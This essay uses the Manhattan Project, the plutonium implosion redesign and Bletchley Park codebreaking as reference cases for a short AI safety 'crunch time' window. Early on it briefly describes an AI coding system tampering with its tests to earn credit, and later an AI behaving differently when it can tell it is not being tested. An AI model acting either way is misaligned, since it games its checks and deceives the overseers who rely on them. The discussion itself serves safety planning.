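# What Past Crash Programs and Crises Show About a Months-Long AI Safety Window

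## What a months-long AI safety window is and why people compare it with past crises

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its planning focuses on the last months before AI systems outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, when AI will already be speeding up the research that produces the next AI systems. Many researchers call this period crunch time and expect a large share of the decisive safety work to happen then. Because nobody has lived through such a period, people who want to know what could get done in it look to earlier emergencies, especially the wartime project that built the atomic bomb and the hurried development of Covid-19 vaccines.

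### Alignment and automated AI research

The central technical problem in these plans is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behavior rule by rule. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on examples and tests. A system that scores well may or may not do what its developers wanted. For example, if a coding system earns credit whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests.

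People can catch much of this by looking while a system is weaker than they are, but that gets harder as its work outgrows what they can check. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment at OpenAI, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). (Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every area. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Christiano hopes AI systems will find the missing solution themselves during the period of rapid acceleration.

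Automated AI research is research in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers did. Human researchers come up with an idea for a better training method, write the code, run the experiment on many chips, read the result and try again. Once AI systems can do all of this, a company can use far more copies of them than it could hire researchers, and each improved generation helps build the next. Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, she said that progress people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then arrive in a year or two, or even in six months.

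### How long crunch time might last

Alignment researchers have used the term "crunch time" since at least 2021 for a last stretch of a few months to a few years. *Slowing AI*, a short post on the value of delay, places it shortly before companies deploy the critical models. Cotra chooses a more definite starting point, when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading company and the outside world has found out. She spoke of six, 12 or 18 months from then until radical superintelligence, and treated 12 as the likely default.

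She said 12 months is "just not enough time" and would rather see the world take ten or twenty years over the same transition. Her plan is to redirect AI labor from building better AI to protective work, which needs a window of at least six months to a year. She said that if the jump to superintelligence took days or weeks, the plan would not work, and probably nobody would even notice in time.

These figures are one well-informed person's judgment and aren't based on measurements. They also depend on somebody raising the alarm promptly. If a company kept its progress secret for the first five months of a 12-month window, everyone else would have only seven months left.

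Most public forecasts are about when the transition will happen, not how long it will last. In 2025 Cotra expected AI to beat the best human experts at any job done remotely from a computer in the early 2030s. Others have since given or hinted at earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to be improving itself within a few years. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that, unless somebody slows development, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In that case, there may be little time before the window opens. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow automated AI research deliberately.

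*Slowing AI* gives several reasons to expect so much of the work to happen so late. Researchers will have stronger models by then, and they will waste less effort on the wrong designs because they will know better what the dangerous systems look like. Governments and companies will also be paying attention. Much of this holds only if the people involved realize how little time is left, and by then there will be many more of them with conflicting aims. Some work also cannot wait. Cotra's example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases, which takes a long time however capable the AI has become.

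### Reasoning from a reference class

Suppose a town plans a library, and the architect promises to finish it in 12 months. A cautious councillor sets that schedule aside and looks up the last five libraries of that size in the region, which took 14, 18, 20, 23 and 30 months. She starts from the middle value, 20, and adjusts for known differences. Clearing the site took the other towns about three months, and this site is already clear, so she lowers her forecast to 17 months.

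The five earlier libraries are the councillor's reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. Forecasters call the result an outside view because it relies on how similar projects went and mostly ignores the details of the plan. Its great strength is that it captures the delays that happen in real projects but that nobody writes into a schedule. Its weakness is that the forecast depends on which cases she chooses. She would have got a different number if she had used all public buildings. If her records omit libraries that towns abandoned half-built, selection bias will make her forecast too optimistic.

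Two careful people can apply this method to AI and reach very different conclusions. Cotra described one such dispute over how much AI will speed up economic growth. One camp looks at the last 100 to 150 years, when electricity, television and computers arrived and growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year. The other looks at the last 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year to 2%, and sees no reason for the acceleration to stop. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about a thousand. Each camp also has an explanation for why the other is wrong, so discussion has not narrowed the disagreement.

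Crunch time is a harder case because there are no earlier AI transitions to put in the reference class. The class has to be built on looser similarities: a hard technical problem, a deadline, and often a crash program, which is a project given exceptional money, priority and authority to meet the deadline. A handful of wars, epidemics and industrial accidents will not yield a reliable median. Planners may still learn from them what made speed possible and what its downsides were, and can then ask whether the same conditions hold for AI.

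In *Hinges and crises* (2022), Jan Kulveit and the pseudonymous technicalities explicitly compared an AI crisis with Covid-19. They thought lessons from Covid could carry over to a crisis that unfolds over weeks or years, in which governments have some role, the danger is at least partly visible, and the public is involved. They had in mind an AI transition in which officials struggle to understand events but still have options, or one in which much of academia suddenly turns to a subject that a small group used to study. They expected Covid to teach much less about a system that escapes and transforms the world within hours.

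A commenter, Donald Hobson, replied that the fast and invisible version was the one to worry about, in which a researcher runs some code, a number goes up, and nobody outside the laboratory sees anything unusual until it is over. Kulveit gave that scenario less weight, pointing out that the largest recent results had come from teams that spent millions of dollars on computing and knew they were doing something big. If Hobson is right, there is no window, and we can learn little from past crises that lasted months.

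### Who compares AI with what

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent systems, compared the AI debate to the one over Covid. He recalled one loud camp that wanted endless lockdown and another that wanted to let the virus spread. He thought it was better to develop vaccines as fast as possible, with masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. He saw a similar split over AI, between those who wanted to shut everything down and those who wanted to press ahead. Instead, he proposed an "Operation Warp Speed for AGI alignment", named after the US government's program to speed up Covid vaccines. The best machine-learning researchers would join billion-dollar efforts to solve alignment, while independent auditors checked new models for catastrophic abilities.

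Aschenbrenner concluded from the vaccines that a technical advance can remove a painful trade-off. Vaccines that work do this, but the pandemic can't show whether money and talent would solve alignment on a similar schedule. He also left out the government, which was central to the original vaccine effort, and wrote that a large private effort could do the job. He thought a six-month pause in 2023 would accomplish little, because companies would spend the time preparing bigger training runs and there was too little good alignment research for extra time to help. He allowed that a pause might be worth having at some later "crunch time", with stronger models and a larger research effort to make use of it.

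Aschenbrenner has changed his mind about the government's role. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts that by his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* he expected the state to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, even though he described himself there as someone who would almost never favor heavy government involvement in industry. He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, and he predicts that 2027 will be the last year to feel "a little normal", as Lutz (2026) reports in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that his investor letter of November 2026 forecasts "full-on superintelligence in 2028". He now has a financial stake in these forecasts, though he held similar views before he had one.

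Samuel Hammond chose the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, as his precedent. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes a project with five functions. It would bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would build government-owned data centers under the highest security, with no connection to outside networks. It would compel the companies to work together on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities. It would give academic scientists testbeds for studying the insides of large models. It would also give government agencies a platform for training their own models, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

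Hammond conceded that the Manhattan Project analogy "is not perfect". He used it to contrast his approach with that of people who would make AI safe by pausing it, since the wartime project tried to master the bomb rather than slow its development. He proposed that the government spend several billion dollars on models more powerful than any company could justify commercially, so that officials would see dangerous abilities years before they reached the market. By his figures, the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, and training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost no more than $200 million. He accepted that his proposal might produce a superintelligence early, but preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions.

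Hammond's proposal is easy to confuse with another of nearly the same name. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a US commission on relations with China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". That project is meant to build the technology. Hammond's would also build it, up to a point, but in order to study it. In November 2026, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond still called the prospect of superintelligence automating its own research an urgent question of national readiness.

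Chris van Merwijk had used the same comparison a year before Hammond and found it discouraging. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022), he imagined that leading scientists and officials realize late that AGI is months or a few years away and likely to end in catastrophe. They start a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best people in the field. He doubted that even 40 highly motivated and well-funded top AI scientists could solve alignment in a few years, because there was not enough of a roadmap and conceptual progress is hard to divide among many workers. He granted that things might look different nearer the time. In the meantime, he thought researchers should make the danger clear enough that top scientists would agree on what the problem is, and should narrow the possible approaches until a large team could take one up and scale it.

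A commenter on *Manhattan project for aligned AI* pointed out that the theory of the bomb was much more advanced when that project began than the theory of aligned AI was in 2022. Research has advanced since then, and AI systems can now contribute to it. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that he and his colleagues do not believe the field is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI accelerating the work. They want many years of slowdown. Christiano, by contrast, hopes that AI will find the answer during the acceleration, which assumes that this may at least be possible.

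### Five questions to ask of a past case

The people in these disputes are often appealing to different parts of the same history. Five questions help to pull the parts apart.

1. What advance work existed? Advance work is the knowledge, tools, people and institutions already there when the window opened. If a project took three years and rested on decades of theory, its speed is encouraging only to someone who has the equivalent of the theory. Van Merwijk's doubt is mostly about this.

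2. What did people make inside the window? Building a factory, choosing between two known designs and having a new idea are different kinds of work, and there is no reason to expect money to speed them up equally.

3. How did people know that it worked? The councillor can walk into her library. A developer whose AI system behaves well in every test still has to wonder how it will behave when it is more capable, or when it can tell that nobody is testing it. Where an emergency team could check its answer quickly and cheaply, its success may say little about a problem that lacks such a check.

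4. Who could decide? Hammond would compel the companies and Aschenbrenner, in 2023, would have persuaded them. Cotra described how a grant at her own organization started with a junior employee and climbed through two, three or sometimes four layers of approval, and she did not know what process would suit a sudden decision to spend a billion dollars. In a window of six months, a few weeks of that is a serious loss.

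5. What did an error cost, and could anyone undo it? Some emergency teams could fail on Tuesday and try something else on Wednesday. Others had one attempt, or were giving a treatment to millions of healthy people. False alarms have a price as well: Aschenbrenner worried in 2023 about crying wolf, since he thought many of the available ways to slow AI down would work only once.

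## The Manhattan Project and the redesign of the plutonium bomb

The US effort to build an atomic bomb took more than twice as long as the three years usually given for the Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) counts 6.5 years from the discovery of nuclear fission to a working bomb. Ord divides this time into roughly half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment, and uses the name Manhattan Project only for the last three years.

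Those last three years also include an emergency much closer in length to the windows AI planners have in mind. In July 1944 Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had to abandon its main design for a plutonium weapon. It tested a replacement 364 days later.

### Three slow years

In fission, a neutron strikes the nucleus of an atom such as uranium and splits it, which releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and by the following April the *New York Times* was discussing large fission explosions. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. The government set up a Uranium Committee that October under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Over the next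 three years the program spent about $15 million.

Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources, but a gap in their knowledge of the physics also held the Americans back. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a uranium bomb needs. Slow neutrons split it more readily than fast ones, so a bomb designed around slow neutrons seemed natural. Such a bomb would fizzle because the heat would drive the uranium apart before most of it had reacted. Ord says the US program went two years without noticing this or considering fast neutrons.

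The British had got further. A committee codenamed MAUD, building on work by the refugee physicists Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, concluded in 1941 that a pure enough mass of uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. Britain sent the report to the US, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had responded. He told Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington.

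Ord gives Oliphant much of the credit for what followed, but Oliphant probably mattered more for giving Lawrence the British results than for informing the people in charge. *The Manhattan Project*, F. G. Gosling's official history, recounts that Briggs was not the only official with a copy of the British report, since Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime civilian research, received a draft in July 1941. By September, according to the Nuclear Museum, Conant was saying that nothing significant would happen unless they went in "with everything we've got".

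Full commitment still came 14 months after that draft. The US Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* traces the steps. On 9 October 1941 Bush briefed Roosevelt and got permission to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. On 6 November a review led by the physicist Arthur Compton confirmed the main British conclusions. Roosevelt gave written approval on 19 January 1942, after the US had entered the war. By that spring the program had plenty of money but too little time, so the last part of Ord's "minor" phase was already very different from the first. In September Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge, and the project got high priority for scarce supplies.

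### Insight and grind

The US program spent about $1.83 billion, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Nearly all of it was spent in the three years after September 1942, which cost more than 100 times as much as the three years before. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US GDP, though the program's total cost equaled only nine days of American war spending. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people. Because working conditions were bad and turnover was high, about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. About two-thirds of the money and labor went into construction.

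| Part of the program | Share of cost, from Ord |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium separation) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and aircrew training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Compton's review estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million. It cost about $1.1 billion. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, accounted for about 8% of the total.

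Ord splits the work into "insight" and "grind". Insight is the sudden progress that highly talented people can make, such as a theoretical breakthrough in science or engineering. Grind is steady progress that comes from large amounts of money or less skilled labor. He accepts that many tasks fall in between.

Money bought an enormous amount of routine work but did much less to produce insight. Scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find, because radar and other war projects also needed them. The US had so many good ones partly because of its large network of well-funded universities, and partly because Hitler had forced many Jewish scientists out of Europe. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, and he thinks no country could have gained many more elite scientists within the 6.5 years. Scientists' 8% share of the budget is therefore a poor measure of how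 much the project depended on them.

The most obvious way to separate uranium isotopes was the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Wartime engineers ran into practical trouble with it and turned to other methods. After the war, small teams got it to work with existing engineering techniques, and it proved about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord thinks the wartime teams had committed too early to one basic design and then made only small changes to it. This is easier to see in hindsight, but if he is right, much of that $1.1 billion was spent because nobody had a fairly modest idea in time.

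### Starting several routes at once

Uranium-235 and the much more common uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1%. By 1941 physicists had identified seven ways to separate them (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). In the spring of 1942, Conant wrote to Bush that the leading methods for making bomb material looked equally promising. He added that any of them might be delayed by six months or a year, and that dropping some now might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

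So the project funded several methods in parallel because nobody knew which would work. One huge plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium isotopes by sending charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. Another used gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through a porous barrier and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Each pass separates the isotopes only a little, so the plant had to repeat the process many times. At Hanford, reactors turned some uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists could extract without separating isotopes because it is a different element.

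Groves and his colleagues had also decided by November 1942 to go straight from research to full-scale production without waiting for pilot plants. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not produce the first self-sustaining chain reaction until December. In October Groves had asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material in a bomb. He expected an error of perhaps 25% or 50%. They told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from ten to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and 1,000 guests.

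Building at risk means paying for factories before tests show that the product works. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) singles out the uranium plants as an aggressive case. The plutonium side did have a pilot reactor, X-10 at Oak Ridge, but the chemical company DuPont was designing and building the full-scale plant at Hanford at the same time. If X-10 revealed a problem, most of the commitments would already have been made.

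*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, attributes a large part of the Manhattan Project's cost to its deadline. It notes that many countries later built bombs, or came close, at much lower cost. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the deadline's effect, because the later programs began knowing that a bomb was possible.

By the spring of 1944 none of the separation methods had enriched uranium enough. In June Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference to concentrate the lighter isotope. The project had passed over this method earlier because it could not reach weapons grade on its own, but the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it independently for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. By April 1945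 the project had confirmed that the best arrangement was to use the methods in sequence, with the thermal plant feeding the gaseous diffusion plant, which fed the electromagnetic one. Lenfle thinks the usual theory of parallel approaches, in which managers try several methods and keep the best one, misses that managers can also add a method late and combine it with the others.

### Why a plutonium gun would not work

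In the simplest bomb design, an explosive charge fired one piece of uranium or plutonium down a gun barrel into another. Each piece was below the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, and the two together were above it. Los Alamos put most of its early effort into a plutonium gun because plutonium was less familiar than uranium. A design that worked for plutonium would need only minor changes for uranium.

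A stray neutron could start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together. The energy released would then force the material apart, and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos wanted its plutonium gun to fire at about 3,000 feet per second, but even at that speed the projectile would take a third of a millisecond to travel one foot. The material therefore had to emit very few neutrons of its own. Some heavy nuclei split without being hit, which is called spontaneous fission, and each split releases neutrons.

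Emilio Segrè's group was measuring how often plutonium underwent spontaneous fission. Hoddeson and Westfall's *Introduction* to a history of the laboratory (2010) describes three of his graduate students driving every day to a log cabin full of electronics, 14 miles from the main site. At first they had only minute samples, made with a particle accelerator at Berkeley. The first reactor-made plutonium arrived from X-10 in April 1944, and its rate of spontaneous fission was five times that of the Berkeley samples.

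The cause was plutonium-240, an isotope that forms when some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron. It splits spontaneously much more often than plutonium-239. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this could happen, but Physics Today's *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission* explains that the surprise was how much plutonium-240 the reactor had made. Segrè's group kept measuring until July and kept getting the same result. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun.

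They had few alternatives. The gun was already close to the upper limit of standard design, and a higher muzzle velocity would have made it much heavier, since the weight grew with the square of the velocity. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240. That would have required isotope separation, which plutonium was supposed to avoid, on two isotopes even closer in mass than those of uranium. The project could have relied on uranium alone. On 7 August Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable with one uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. But relying on uranium alone would have made the plutonium from Hanford, where a fifth of the project's money went, useless for the war.

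The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium would go off together and crush it inward. This brings the material together much faster than a gun can. It also makes the metal denser, so less of it is needed for a chain reaction. In the summer of 1944, an implosion weapon was "a long shot," according to the Department of Energy's history of the decision.

### What Los Alamos already knew about implosion

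Implosion was a long shot, but it already had more than a year of work behind it. The physicist Richard Tolman had proposed a version of the idea before Los Alamos opened, and Robert Serber mentioned it in his introductory lectures there in April 1943. Seth Neddermeyer heard it in the audience and took it up enthusiastically. Seidel's *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'* describes how Neddermeyer's group set off explosives around iron pipes, varied the charges and studied the remains. William Parsons, who ran weapons engineering, thought the gun design was more practical and gave implosion a low priority.

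In the autumn of 1943, John von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician who had worked on shaped explosive charges, showed that a faster, more symmetrical implosion would need less bomb material, so it could be worth having even if the plutonium gun worked. On 28 October the laboratory's governing board decided to push the implosion program. George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert from Harvard, came to lead the explosives work, and a new site for it was built between December and May.

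The laboratory found more problems as it studied implosion more closely. A detonation spreads outward from the point where it starts, so lighting a ball of explosive at several points pushes the core unevenly. Photographs of imploding cylinders showed jets of material racing ahead of the rest, though some people wondered whether the jets were optical illusions. James Tuck, a British physicist with experience combining different explosives to focus a detonation, led a group that set out to make explosive lenses. These would reshape the separate outward waves into a single wave closing in on the core from all sides. Von Neumann suggested a workable lens design. By May 1944, Luis Alvarez and his student Lawrence Johnson had a system for firing all the detonators at once, and the laboratory was using IBM calculating machines to work on the equations for the flow.

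According to the chapter *Technical Review to August 1944* in *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), implosion was a standby during the laboratory's first six months, had caught up with the gun in priority by the end of 1943, and had much larger facilities by April 1944. In practice, the chapter adds, people and engineering work moved over more slowly than the formal decision implied. Some other accounts make implosion sound like a neglected backup until the crisis. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith had access to the laboratory's own records, and the volume on the war years dates from 1946.

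So by 17 July 1944, Los Alamos had done nearly nine months of serious work on implosion, following a small program that began earlier. Ord doubts that the bomb would have been ready in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and the physicist Edward Teller, who were all already involved by then. Van Merwijk's critic said that the bomb project had begun with far better theory than AI alignment had in 2022, and could have said the same of the redesign.

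Ord also suggests that discovering the plutonium problem so late may have helped. If the scientists had known from the start that plutonium required implosion, they might have given up on plutonium. Nobody can test that, but when they discovered the problem, they had an alternative partly because Groves and Oppenheimer had decided at the outset not to rely on a single bomb design.

### The year from July 1944 to Trinity

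Lenfle writes that Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in two weeks. The Department of Energy dates the reorganization to July and Hawkins and colleagues date it to August, which would fit a mid-July decision carried out over the following weeks. Robert Bacher led a new division for implosion experiments and bomb design, and Kistiakowsky led another for the explosives. Hans Bethe continued to lead theory, while Parsons concentrated on assembling and delivering the complete weapon. Committees drawn from several divisions handled overlapping work, and the laboratory's scientists could discuss the whole problem with one another.

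Oppenheimer could move so many people because work on the gun no longer required them. By August engineers had thoroughly proved the fast plutonium gun, and the uranium version could be slower, so it posed no new basic difficulties. The change of design also made it easier to purify the plutonium. The gun had required plutonium with no more than a few parts per million of some light elements. Implosion could tolerate more, so the chemists, who had nearly reached the old standard, were able to simplify their methods. Meanwhile, according to Seidel, the laboratory's staff rose from about 1,100 to more than 2,500 within a year.

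Much of the difficulty was in observing the implosion, which happens in a tiny fraction of a second inside exploding material. Hawkins and colleagues list five methods the laboratory used: X-rays, magnetic fields, a betatron (a type of electron accelerator), electrical contacts, and a radioactive source at the center of the sphere. Engineers could test a lens or a detonator on ordinary metal, examine the result, and change the design without using any plutonium. This let them find and fix many failures before the one test that used plutonium.

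Los Alamos froze the implosion design very late, probably on 28 February 1945, seven and a half months after giving up the plutonium gun. The history of Los Alamos that contains *Uranium and Plutonium* (2010) divides the work at the same point, with one chapter on finding the design, from August to February, and another on building the device, from March to July. Both stages involved some insight and a lot of tedious work. When the crisis began, nobody had yet shown that the parts of an implosion bomb would work together. Lenfle writes that the knowledge needed for implosion was almost nonexistent at that point, which seems too strong given the lens and detonator work of the previous spring.

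The schedule slipped slightly. Groves had told Marshall to expect implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. The first device was ready for a test on 16 July, about two weeks after that quarter ended.

Groves had approved the test despite his reluctance over its cost. Los Alamos saw no need to explode a uranium gun bomb before using one on Hiroshima, because the weapon was much simpler and field trials of the gun had eased the remaining doubts. Implosion was too uncertain to use without a full trial. In the Trinity test, the laboratory set off a device in the New Mexico desert with the same implosion mechanism as the bomb it meant to drop. The device exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which made it clear that it had worked.

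A fizzle would have been nearly as easy to recognize. It would have used up scarce plutonium and set the laboratory back some weeks or months, but the laboratory could have tried again, and it still had the uranium bomb. Kistiakowsky had imagined this outcome in a mock forecast for the program in the spring of 1944. In it, a design with some chance of working would be ready by October, a test would fail in November or December, everyone would return to "frantic work," and he would go mad and be locked up.

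## Codebreaking in the Second World War

The codebreakers at Bletchley Park faced a problem that kept changing, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, who worked with plutonium, a material with fixed properties. Britain had gathered the codebreakers in 1939 at Bletchley, a country house north-west of London. The Germans changed their cipher settings every night and occasionally changed the cipher machine itself. Most of the decrypted messages were of little use after a few days.

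### The Enigma and its daily key

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on the Enigma, a portable machine that looked like a typewriter with lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three rotors, wheels with scrambled wiring inside. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by another path, and a lamp lit up beside the enciphered letter. The rotors moved as the operator typed, so three presses of A might produce Q, D and L. A recipient whose machine had the same settings could type QDL and get AAA.

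The Germans used printed lists to keep the settings on their Enigma machines matched, as Wilcox (2024) explains in *Solving the Enigma*. Each day's entry, called the daily key, listed the rotors to use and their order, the ring setting for each rotor, and the letters to connect on the plugboard. The operator then chose a new starting position for the rotors for each message.

An army operator picked three rotors from a box of five, which gives 60 possible orders. Three rotors with 26 positions each have 17,576 starting positions, and ten plugboard cables can pair up letters in about 150 trillion ways. Multiplying these gives almost 159 quintillion settings, the figure in McKay (2020), *Behind the veil of secrecy*. A machine that tried a million settings a second would need about five million years to test them all.

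Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, described the codebreakers' routine in his talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993). Ultra was intelligence from the more important ciphers. The keys changed at midnight and the work began again, sometimes on 30 separate Enigma ciphers at once. At their best, the codebreakers had the highest-priority keys by breakfast, and could then read the rest of that day's messages as soon as the radio operators intercepted them. Hinsley thought an Enigma message was useless if it was read a week late.

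### How a guess shortened the search

The codebreakers started with a crib, a stretch of German that they guessed a message contained, such as WETTERBERICHT ("weather report"). Because of its reflector, an Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself. The codebreakers could therefore slide the crib's 13 letters along the intercepted text and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself. On average, this rules out about 40% of the wrong positions.

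Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, designed a machine called the bombe to exploit what remained. For a given rotor position, suppose the plugboard pairs E with K. If the rotors turn K into T at a point where the crib has an E, the plugboard must pair T with the cipher letter opposite that E. If that cipher letter also appears elsewhere in the crib, the reasoning can continue from there and, with luck, lead back to E. If the chain then implies that E is paired with M, the first assumption was wrong. When all 26 possible partners for E fail in this way, that rotor position is impossible.

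The bombe did this reasoning with electric current, without searching the plugboard's 150 trillion arrangements. It ran through 60 times 17,576 rotor settings, or about a million, and stopped at those it could not rule out. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, added wiring that used the fact that if A is plugged to E, E is plugged to A. According to Wilcox, this cut the number of stops from thousands to a few. An operator tried each of them on a checking machine, and the right one produced readable German, so it was clear that the method had worked.

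The bombes were useless without cribs. One source of cribs was the simpler hand ciphers, which Bletchley could break and which carried some of the same messages to German units without an Enigma. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* describes how the Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines just so that the Germans would announce, in both kinds of cipher, that they had cleared them.

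### The Polish inheritance

The method rested on nearly seven years of Polish work. Poland's cipher bureau hired three mathematicians in 1932, and one of them, Marian Rejewski, used equations to work out the rotors' wiring. His equations had too many unknowns until French intelligence passed on documents it had bought from a German official. He also guessed that the Germans had connected the plugboard to the rotors in plain alphabetical order, a possibility the British had never tried.

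By 1938 the Poles had a machine, the bomba, that could find settings in two hours or less. Then the Germans gave operators five rotors to choose from instead of three. This raised the number of rotor orders from six to 60, so the Poles would have needed ten times as much machinery. On 25 and 26 July 1939, about five weeks before Germany invaded, they showed the British and French everything they had.

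Turing noticed that the Polish approach relied on the way German operators announced each message's starting position, a procedure the Germans had already changed once. He built his method around guessed text so that another such change would not defeat it. An early bombe was helping with old naval messages by June 1940, and the version with Welchman's wiring went into service in August or September. The first machines took six weeks each to build. The manufacturer later finished one a week and made about 210 during the war.

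The British took a year to get from the Polish handover to a working bombe, which is fast, but they had started with the rotor wiring, a copy of the machine and proof that its cipher could be broken. The German navy's cipher still took longer to break. Its operators chose three of eight rotors, which gives 336 possible orders, and took the starting positions from a book. The British seized two German weather ships in planned raids to get the keys for June and July 1941. Reading those two months of messages taught them enough to break the main naval cipher from August without captured keys.

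### Twenty clerks

By that autumn a shortage of clerks and typists was holding up the work. On 21 October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues bypassed their superiors and wrote to the Prime Minister, Winston Churchill. They had enough bombes, but, as they explained in *Letter to Winston Churchill (1941)* (reprinted 2004), the section that ran their punched-card machines had stopped working nights, which delayed the naval keys by at least 12 hours every day. About 20 untrained clerks would be enough to restart the night shift. Messages from the Middle East had gone undecoded since May for lack of about 20 typists.

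The four had spent months asking through normal channels. They thought they had failed partly because a tiny section with small requests had trouble persuading distant officials that it mattered. Churchill knew who they were because he had visited a few weeks earlier. The next day he told his chief military assistant to "make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* also reproduces the assistant's reply of 18 November, in which he reported that the staff were arriving very rapidly, though not all had come.

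Stuart Milner-Barry, who delivered the letter, remembered that things improved almost from that day. He was recalling this 45 years later and had some stake in the story, but the reply supports his account. Four weeks of attention from the top achieved what months of requests had not, at trivial cost. The staff at Bletchley grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. The next crisis came three months after the letter, and extra clerks could not solve it.

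### The ten months without the U-boat cipher

On 1 February 1942 the German submarines (U-boats) in the Atlantic switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor and a separate cipher, which Bletchley called Shark. The codebreakers already knew the new rotor's wiring, because in December a U-boat had used it prematurely and then resent the message with three rotors. But the Germans had also replaced the codebook that U-boats used to shorten their weather reports, and those reports had been a main source of cribs.

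The fourth rotor had 26 positions, so a bombe search took 26 times as long. Erskine gives about 17 hours for one bombe to try 60 rotor orders on a three-rotor machine, and 442 hours if the fourth rotor was in full use. The other two rows below apply the same rates to the navy's 336 rotor orders.

| Enigma setting to find | Rotor orders | Time for one bombe to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Three rotors | 60 | 17 hours |
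| Three rotors, naval | 336 | about 4 days |
| Four rotors | 60 | 18 days |
| Four rotors, naval | 336 | about 103 days |

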